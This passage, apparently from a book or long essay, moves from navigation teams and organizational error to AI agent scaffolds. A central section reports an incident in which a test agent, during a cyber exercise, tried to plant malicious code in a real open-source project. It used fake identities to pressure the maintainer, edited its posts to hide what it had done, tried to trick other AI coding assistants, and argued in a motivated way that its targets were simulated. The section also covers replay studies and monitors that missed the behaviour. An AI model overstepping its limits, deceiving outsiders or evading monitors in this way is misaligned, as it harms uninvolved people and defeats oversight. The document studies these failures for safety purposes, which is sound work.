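Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, found that navigation teams on several ships made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them. An observer who saw only the positions the teams delivered would not have guessed how many mistakes they made.

The method of plotting exposed many errors. Two lines are enough to give a position, but they will usually cross somewhere even if one is wrong. Suppose a bearing taker misreads the direction of a landmark 2,000 yards away by ten degrees. The line will pass about 350 yards from the ship, and with only one other line the plotter will get a false position with no sign that it is wrong. A third line makes the error visible, because three good bearings form a small triangle on the chart and a bad one makes the triangle larger. The plotter can then ask for the bearings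 again.

The Navy's training also helped the team catch mistakes. Beginners took bearings and moved on to recording and plotting as they gained experience, so information passed from junior members to people who had once done the junior jobs. A plotter who saw a strange number often knew what mistake could have produced it. Seifert and Hutchins think this was a fortunate accident. Team members could also see and overhear one another, and many corrected mistakes in one another's work.

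Some ships added an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the work without taking part. The evaluator could check whether the plotted position made sense given the ship's actual surroundings, which a sailor busy with numbers might not do. But this left one fewer skilled person to help navigate, and the evaluator often caught an error later than someone doing the work could have. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify such trade-offs. A heavy workload produced more errors and left people less time to notice them.

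The team also had to train its own replacements while it worked. In one case a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 4 p.m. The novice marked off four hours' travel from the harbour. If the ship was ten miles out and making ten knots, that point was 40 miles from harbour, so the ship would have reached it at 3 p.m. and returned at 7 p.m. The right method is to set aside the hour it would take to get home from the present position and split the other three hours evenly between going out and coming back, which means turning back at 1:30 p.m. An experienced sailor explained why the novice's plan would fail. Such corrections taught the novice and anyone else who heard them, though on a busy bridge they were sometimes only complaints.

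### A new routine after the compass failed

On one trip into harbour, a breakdown in the ship's engineering plant knocked out the gyrocompass. The bearing takers could now measure a landmark's direction only from the ship's bow. Before the plotter could draw a line, someone had to add four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

The heading now came from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north. If the four numbers were 40, 3, 14 and 60 degrees, the true bearing would be their sum, 117 degrees.

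Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions. But the first three numbers are the same for all bearings taken at one time, so the team could add those once and then add each relative bearing, which takes five additions. The team did not begin with this method. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a rather chaotic search in which members tried different ways of doing the sums and sharing them out before they settled into a stable pattern. Some changes came from deliberate thought, but the new division of labour came mostly from individuals adjusting to whatever seemed to need doing next. Hutchins concludes that the organization found the solution before any of its members did.

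This incident shows that a group can develop a sensible procedure that nobody designed, though one incident can't show how often teams recover this well. In the auction with random traders, by contrast, the experimenters fixed the procedure in advance, and it could not change when the traders did badly.

### Decisions that solve no problem

Many organizations lack the navigation team's clear goal and constant feedback. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) studies organizations, such as universities, where goals are unclear, people do not fully understand how their work produces results, and participants come and go. It compares a decision there to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Such an organization, it says, includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer".

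Suppose a university committee meets to choose a new timetable. A professor wants to talk about parking, an administrator has software that the university bought for another purpose, and the dean attends only the first meeting. The committee's choice will depend partly on who happens to attend and what they bring up. The buyer at the chair factory is less likely to be sidetracked, because the routine determines which problem the order for oak is meant to solve.

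Cohen and colleagues simulated ten decision makers, ten choices and 20 problems over 20 periods. Sometimes the decision makers worked on a choice until they had solved the problems attached to it. But they often made a choice before any problem reached it, or only after its problems had moved on to another choice, and these decisions solved nothing. Solving problems was not the most common way of deciding under most of the conditions they tried. The results depend on assumptions about how people and problems move between choices, so the simulation shows how an organization can become this incoherent but not how many do.

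### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Clear goals and procedures do not prevent disaster if the procedures all rely on the same mistake. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people aboard. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. The receiver's display showed this switch in small letters, which the officers did not notice.

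The officers had decided to trust the receiver, and their routine gave them no reason to reconsider for the rest of the voyage. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a chart, as required, but they took the position from the same receiver that guided the autopilot, so the plots always agreed with the planned route. The ship also had a receiver for Loran, a separate radio navigation system that could have revealed the error, but the officers kept it as a backup and did not compare the two receivers' positions.

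On the second evening, an officer saw a buoy on the radar about where the first buoy of the Boston approach should have been, but it was a different buoy. Another officer never saw the second buoy of the approach, but told the captain that the ship had passed it. About a day and a half after leaving Bermuda, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost business.

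*On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* tries to reconstruct how the situation looked to the crew, and argues that it would be premature to respond to such accidents by removing people from the work. Dozens of consistent plots were weak evidence that the equipment worked, because each one compared the receiver with itself, but they probably looked like strong evidence to the officers. Navy ships often had a more independent check. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on a mariners' forum, a commenter who saw Navy bridges at work from 1972 to 1987 recalls a second team in another room that plotted the position by radar at the same time.

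### Sailors and copies of a model

Hutchins deliberately described the navigation team in the language of computing. In his review of the book, the sociologist of science Bruno Latour highlights its claim that computers may be good models of societies but poor models of individual minds. On this view, a scaffold that passes written results from one model call to the next is more like a ship's bridge than a brain. Engineers at Anthropic made the reverse comparison when they likened coding sessions to shift work and Claudius's purchasing procedure to bureaucracy. The prompt and stored files supply a model's decision premises, much as the budget and records supply the buyer's.

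The comparison is weaker where a team depends on differences between its members. A plotter catches a bearing taker's error partly because the two think about the number differently. Copies of one model can share blind spots even when they work under different instructions, as Claudius and its supervisor did. A team of copies may therefore be like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, whose many checks all depended on one source.

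More discussion between the copies won't necessarily help. Hutchins simulated groups of small neural networks that had to interpret the same situation, and found that when the networks influenced one another strongly from the start, they could all settle on one interpretation early and then keep it despite contrary evidence. Groups that communicated less at first had time to form separate views. A scaffold can do the same by collecting every model's answer before any model sees the others' answers.

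Working on the navigation team also changed the sailors. A sailor who learned from a mistake carried the lesson to the next job and could later recognize the same mistake in a beginner. With a model, a correction lasts only if the scaffold stores it and puts it into later prompts. But a stored correction can reach every copy of the model at once, while each new sailor has to learn the lesson again.

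People also have personal reasons for doing a job well or badly. Hutchins notes that team members "cannot be described entirely in computational terms", because rank and identity affect whom they talk to and how. Keller and Bazerman add that everyone aboard depends on each person doing the assigned job, whatever their mood. A careless bearing taker may go aground with everyone else. In the chair factory, the sales manager has a personal interest in exposing late deliveries that the production manager would rather not discuss. A copy of a model acting as sales manager has no salary or career at stake, and will press the point only as far as its training and instructions lead it to. Private motives can also hide errors, as they may have when the officer reported a buoy that nobody had seen.

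Liability also works differently. A ship's officer can lose a licence or end up in court, and so has a reason to question a doubtful order. If an AI agent causes harm, the law can punish the company that built or used it, but not the agent. The company therefore has a reason to add checks, while the agent's own caution depends on how its maker trained it.

People can also refuse. A large firm usually needs many employees to carry out a harmful plan, and any of them may object, resign or report it. Models refuse some requests too, as Claudius did. But if copies of one model fill every job and a request is worded so that one copy accepts it, the others will probably accept it too.

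## A test agent that attacked a real software project

A scaffold that keeps an agent on task will also keep it going when the model has chosen a harmful way to do the task. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In one run of a computer security exercise, an agent worked steadily toward its assigned goal and, to reach it, tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

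### The exercise and the missing safeguards

The agent had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the Institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full ability. No monitor watched for misconduct during the runs, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet against outsiders.

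Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted a malicious change to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware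 on real developers*, it told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

The maintainer refused the change. The Institute's security staff noticed unusual internet traffic on July 28, and the Institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no harm from them, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

### What the scaffold carried forward

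The run was too long for one context window, so the scaffold used compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. The summary contained the task, the limits of the exercise, the attempts so far and a ranked list of next steps, which was enough for the agent to resume the attack where it had stopped. But the summary also preserved the mistake of calling real people "personas", as if the Institute had invented them, and the model started from that description each time it resumed.

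Separate runs also shared information, which nobody had planned. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

### Replaying the attack

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a second study, which the Institute published in October. In the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. These included statements that the maintainer was not an authorised target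 and that the attack would affect real people. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions.

Telling the model that its target was real did not change what it did. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 replays, counting preparation for an attack as attacking. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo any earlier action against the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays.

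A direct order therefore worked much better than facts about the target, though not every time. It might have worked even better in the opening instructions, where an operator would usually put it. The summary also still listed the attack as a next step, so the agent was working from a record that contradicted itself.

### What the model said when asked

The researchers also stopped Mythos 5 at the same point in the task and asked it about its target. With about four clarifications in the summary, it was more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. More clarifications made this answer more common but didn't change how often the model attacked when it was allowed to continue.

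This is a failure of behavioural consistency. Given the same summary, the model rejected the attack when answering a question but carried it out when doing the task. Similarly, Claudius agreed to end discount codes and then kept offering them. Nothing in the scaffold ensured that the agent's judgement affected its actions. The loop prompted the model only for the next action, and the exercise rewarded only a correct flag.

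The gap does not prove that the model's preferences were circular. The questions were about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, not about what the model would do next, and an agent can know that an act is harmful and still do it. Most of the replays would fit a ranking that puts obeying an explicit ban first, finishing the task second and protecting strangers third, but the three attacks that broke the ban would not.

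Asking the model for its judgement before each action might not have repaired the gap either. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its observations did not justify the change. Another model reviewed them and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and evidence for a link in only one.

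Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught four other incidents, in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

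### How other models behaved

Of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, five (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Models that stopped attacking typically did not undo the agent's earlier actions against the maintainer.

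The researchers built 100 simulated exercises to test whether models would start such an attack themselves. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
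| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 stopped at practical obstacles, which a more capable version might get past. Opus 4.8 usually filled its context window before the exercise ended, so it might have scored higher with a larger one.

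Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely reached the last stage of an attack here, but they often continued one in the replays. Preparation counted as continuing in the replays, which explains some of the difference. The summary may explain more of it, because in the replays it presented these models with an attack already under way. If so, a scaffold that faithfully preserves a plan can lead a model to do things it would rarely start on its own.

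Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested on their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models have improved or are better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the Institute and Anthropic.

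Anthropic has some evidence that improved training helps. An experiment in its study of the four other incidents found that adding alignment training made models less likely to interpret evidence in favour of continuing their task. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

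The results for GPT-6 Astra are also hard to interpret. It attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but in 89% of the exercises it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

Other companies' agents have attacked real targets too. By September 2026 OpenAI had published notices on three incidents, including one in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. It had also published nine reports of other misaligned behaviour.

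### Why the agent attacked

Poor test design made the attack possible. The Institute didn't block the agent's internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The Institute also didn't include the kind of ban that stopped the agent in most later replays. But UK AISI found that the agent sometimes went beyond the exercise even when it had the instructions to solve the task properly. Test design also can't explain why Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated exercises and Opus 5.5 in none.

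If the agent sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of the test, the attack was closer to an honest mistake, like Claudius selling a metal cube without knowing its cost. Mythos 5 often stated this belief, and the original summary encouraged it. But the attacks continued after the researchers corrected the summary, including when the model said that real people would suffer. During the original incident, the agent wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

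The model's arguments for the belief were also poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued in a circle, saying that a proper exercise would never target a real person, so this person could not be real. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used them less often, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, because the conclusion that let the task continue shaped how the model interpreted the evidence.

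In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real systems in the other incidents because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the earlier history. The replays really were simulations, so Mythos 5 could have sincerely believed it was in one, but only 9% of them show it considering whether the results of its actions were simulated.

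The Institute attributes the attack mainly to over-persistence, meaning that the agent kept trying to complete its task after it should have stopped. The opening instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". In the simulated exercises, when Mythos 5 did not deliver malicious code, the reason it gave was usually that something had blocked it. Anthropic found no sign in the other incidents that its models had any goal beyond the exercise. But persistence doesn't explain why the agent considered it acceptable to deceive a stranger, when newer models with similar assignments mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful.

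That choice suggests a fault in the model's values, but not a hidden malicious aim. Mythos 5 seems to have given very little weight to harming outsiders compared with finishing the task, unless someone explicitly ordered it to stop. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete a task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which did have access, found no single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the reward explanation.

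## Whether models will take over the scaffold's work

If the market rewards consistent products, models can stay inconsistent only as long as scaffolds compensate, but models may take over that work. Anthropic's engineers dropped parts of their coding scaffold as Claude improved, and some chess networks learned to look ahead without an external search. How much of the scaffold's work models take over depends on whether they become more consistent as they improve and how much of that work they can learn.

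### Errors that change from run to run

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is random and how much repeats. Suppose a coding model tries ten times to fix each of two bugs, and a single test decides whether a fix works. The model fails nine times on the first bug and once on the second. The *error* on each bug is the share of attempts that fail. The *bias* is the gap between the model's average result and a perfect one, which in this example equals the error. The *variance* measures how far individual attempts fall from the average. The error is the squared bias plus the variance.

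| Bug | Error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

*Error-incoherence* is the total variance divided by the total error, or 18% in this case. It is low because most of the error comes from the first bug, where the model fails consistently.

Now suppose a better model fails only once in ten attempts on each bug. Its total error is 0.20 and its variance is still 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 90%. It fails much less often than the old model and varies no more, but a larger share of its error is random.

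The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In all these tests, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors was.

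Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be partly a symptom of incoherence. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, unusually long answers were often a sign that the model had become confused.

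The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Another experiment trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

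To see whether combining answers would help, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, and bias did not change. With the better model's figures above, averaging nine numerical answers at a time would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. A scaffold can easily combine answers to a question, but combining actions is much harder because an agent often cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

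### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of the original version, objects that this definition has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. Under the definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it would hardly ever be wrong, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. The critique adds that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, but the abstract emphasized the exceptions. It also argues that none of the experiments can show how a superintelligent AI would fail.

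In a reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding. They still expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

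The critique is right that a high score is weak evidence that a model has no harmful goals. A model can also fail dangerously with no variance. With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays, which would give it an error-incoherence of zero.

The result for longer tasks is still useful, because random errors are the kind that voting and repeated attempts can remove. The definition of error-incoherence also doesn't guarantee this result. If a model had the same pass rate on every test, its error-incoherence would equal that rate, so it would fall as tasks got harder. But the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones can work on a task for far longer, so the measurements do not show how inconsistent today's models are.

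### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues seemed to find the opposite trend in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had language models choose between pairs of 500 outcomes described in words, and repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then looked for utilities, one number per outcome, that would predict the choices. Such utilities fitted more capable models better, and those models' preferences contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

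The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose a model picks A over B in 70% of samples, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 85%. A single utility function with random noise fits these figures almost exactly, so the model's preferences are coherent. Yet the model still picks B over A in 30% of samples. Hägele and colleagues measured this kind of variation, which fitting the utilities averages out. Error-incoherence also requires a right answer, which a choice between two outcomes may not have.

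*Utility Engineering* is therefore evidence that models' preferences can become coherent without a scaffold and without customers asking for it. The trend may not hold for every kind of choice, since Chawla and colleagues later found signs of several preference rankings within single models. Choosing between written outcomes is also much easier than keeping to one goal through hundreds of actions.

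### One model in several scaffolds

If models had already taken over most of the scaffold's work, moving a good model to a different scaffold would change little. Several studies in 2026 tested this and got very different results.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports some of the largest gaps between scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four scaffolds on 67 multilingual office tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, but GLM-5.1's four scores were within 0.009 of one another.

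Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 difficult command-line tasks in four scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

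Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the choice of scaffold made little difference. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

One of their scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line, and does nothing to manage the model's context. Claude Code has many tools and a long set of instructions, and it summarizes the history when it grows too long. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the two scaffolds' pass rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average across four models. For ordinary software repair, good models seem to need little of what Claude Code adds.

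*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, some lasting up to 12 hours. The models ranked in the same order in all three scaffold settings. Across these settings, each model's average best-of-three score varied by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over all runs varied more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code. The researchers conclude that the scaffold mainly affected how stable the results were from run to run.

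In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. They estimated that, averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, particular pairings of model and scaffold for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Some large gaps arise because the scaffold doesn't suit the task or is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Their own comparison used three mature coding products on coding tasks, where such mismatches are less likely.

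Other gaps are due to chance. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, its pass rates in the three scaffolds differed by at most 0.2 points, but when they repeated the test, two of the rates differed by 3.4 points. *Finding the Right Fit* counts only one run per task, so Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be luck. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 19 tasks in PI is probably too large to be luck.

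The size of a measured improvement also depends on the choice of score. If an agent's chance of passing a task rises from 60% to 80%, its average score rises by 20 points, but its chance of passing at least once in three runs rises only from 94% to 99%. This may partly explain why the best-of-three results in *Beyond Final Scores* barely changed.

Many differences between scaffolds matter only when something goes wrong. In one of the tasks in *Finding the Right Fit*, the model Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. It started an image editor with a command that never finished. The PI scaffold puts no time limit on commands by default, so the run sat idle until its 40-minute deadline. The model made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi K3 then worked out what had gone wrong and completed the task.

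GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, so it did not need the scaffold to set them. This may help explain why it did well there. Kimi K3 did not habitually set time limits and needed the scaffold to do it.

A scaffold's effect depends on the model it is paired with. In Liu and Han's tests, the scaffold OpenCode did not prompt a model to continue when its response hit the length limit. Qwen3.8-27B hit the limit in 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks.

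A scaffold from the model's own maker isn't always the best one. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in a neutral one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its maker's scaffold. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model complied most often of the four when a reviewer checked its work, and least often when it had to search for the policy.

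A scaffold part can also become unnecessary without any change in the model's reasoning. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off, and limited how much text the model could receive in each call. Without automatic summaries, Qwen3.6-35B ran out of room in 67 of its 72 runs on browser tasks, and its average score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. The commercial and open-source scaffolds, which could use the model's full context window, used summaries in only 2% to 5% of runs.

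Whether a better model needs less help from its scaffold depends on the task. According to *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an elaborate scaffold called OpenHands beat the simpler mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a public test of software repair, but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. On more open-ended work, such as generating a whole program, only the stronger models could make good use of an elaborate scaffold. Similarly, the evaluator for Anthropic's web applications helped most with work at the edge of the model's ability.

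The choice of scaffold can greatly affect cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. A customer may therefore prefer one scaffold to another even when both complete the same work.

These studies mostly compare one scaffold with another. Even mini-SWE-agent runs a loop, carries out commands and returns the results, so its good scores do not show that a model could work without a scaffold. Most also measure task success, which is only indirect evidence of how consistently an agent keeps to a goal.

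### Training a model on its scaffold's records

To move a scaffold's work into the model, a developer can record what the model does inside the scaffold and train it to produce the whole record by itself. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested how well this works. They call the model in its scaffold the *teacher* and the model trained on the records the *student*.

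In one experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, solving competition mathematics problems. On its own, the model solved about 31% of them. With the largest version of the scaffold, it solved 43.6%. That version called the model 85 times per problem. It collected 64 separate solutions, had the model combine them four at a time into 16 new ones, and repeated the combining step until one remained.

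The researchers kept only the records that ended in a correct answer and trained students of the same size to write out the attempts and the final solution in one go. The students learned most of what small versions of the scaffold added, but they levelled off at about 36% as the scaffold grew. Adjusting more of the student's parameters during training added only 2.2 points. Training a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap. The larger model may have been better at mathematics from the start, so this result does not show how much it learned from the records.

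Experiments with much smaller networks, trained from scratch on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, gave a similar result. The researchers varied the number of records, their format and the length of training, but students the same size as the teacher never matched it. Larger students matched the teacher and eventually outperformed it. Students the same size as the teacher could learn, at least on problems like those in their training, a simpler scaffold that deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error and tried again.

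### Why a search can be too much for one pass

Gai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the gap. For example, a traveller with a list of direct one-way flights may want to know whether any chain of them leads from Lima to Oslo. A scaffold can find out using a model that can only check for a direct flight from one city to another.

1. The scaffold starts a list of reachable cities that contains only Lima.
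2. It calls the model once for every other city to see whether there is a direct flight from Lima, and adds each city that has one.
3. It does the same for each city it has added, skipping those already on the list.
4. It stops when it reaches Oslo or has no more cities to check.

With N cities this takes at most N² calls, or 10,000 for 100 cities. The scaffold only has to track which cities it has reached and which it still has to check. Each call is easy, and the difficult part is combining the answers.

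The student gets the whole list of flights and has to answer without the scaffold. The proof that some students cannot do this for every list has three parts.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, it can compute in one pass only what a certain kind of simple circuit can. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and their gates can do little more than combine yes-or-no signals and take majority votes. Computer scientists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰.

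Second, a little reasoning still leaves the student limited to TC⁰. Suppose the input has about a million symbols and the student may write only 20 symbols of reasoning, each a 0 or a 1. There are 2²⁰ possible texts, or about a million, and a circuit can check all of them at once with only two more layers. The same holds for larger inputs as long as the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

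Third, the flight problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a computer could solve with very little memory if it guessed correctly at every choice. Simple circuits can translate every other problem in NL into a flight problem, so if the student could solve every flight problem, all of NL would lie within TC⁰. Most specialists believe that NL does not lie within TC⁰, but this is unproved, and the result depends on it.

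### What larger models and longer reasoning can absorb

The theorem applies only to a student that has a fixed number of layers, uses very short reasoning, and must be right about every list of flights, however long. A real model could still handle every list its users are likely to have. A model with more layers can also follow longer chains of flights.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments either. It covers any student with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of parameters, which includes the 4-billion-parameter model that closed the gap. A more ordinary shortage of capacity for the particular problems probably held back the smaller students.

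Longer reasoning matters most for current models, which can write thousands of words before they answer. A model that can write enough can keep the list of reachable cities in its reasoning and search step by step. Gai and colleagues tested a version of this with arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to simplify. A small network that learned to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a scaffold that checked each step. Once it learned to write out 19 or all 20 steps, it did as well alone as with the scaffold.

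A student's context window can still be too small for the scaffold's full record. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter mathematics model, only the largest scaffold the researchers tried gave a clear improvement. They estimated that its full record was more than five times as long as the context window they were considering for training. The scaffold can divide this record among many calls, but a student would have to fit it into one. A student might learn a shorter method, but the researchers did not train a student in this case.

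Training can also make a model more dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when the researchers moved them to another. Such a model has learned to use particular tools and instructions rather than to work without them.

### Scaffolds that models write

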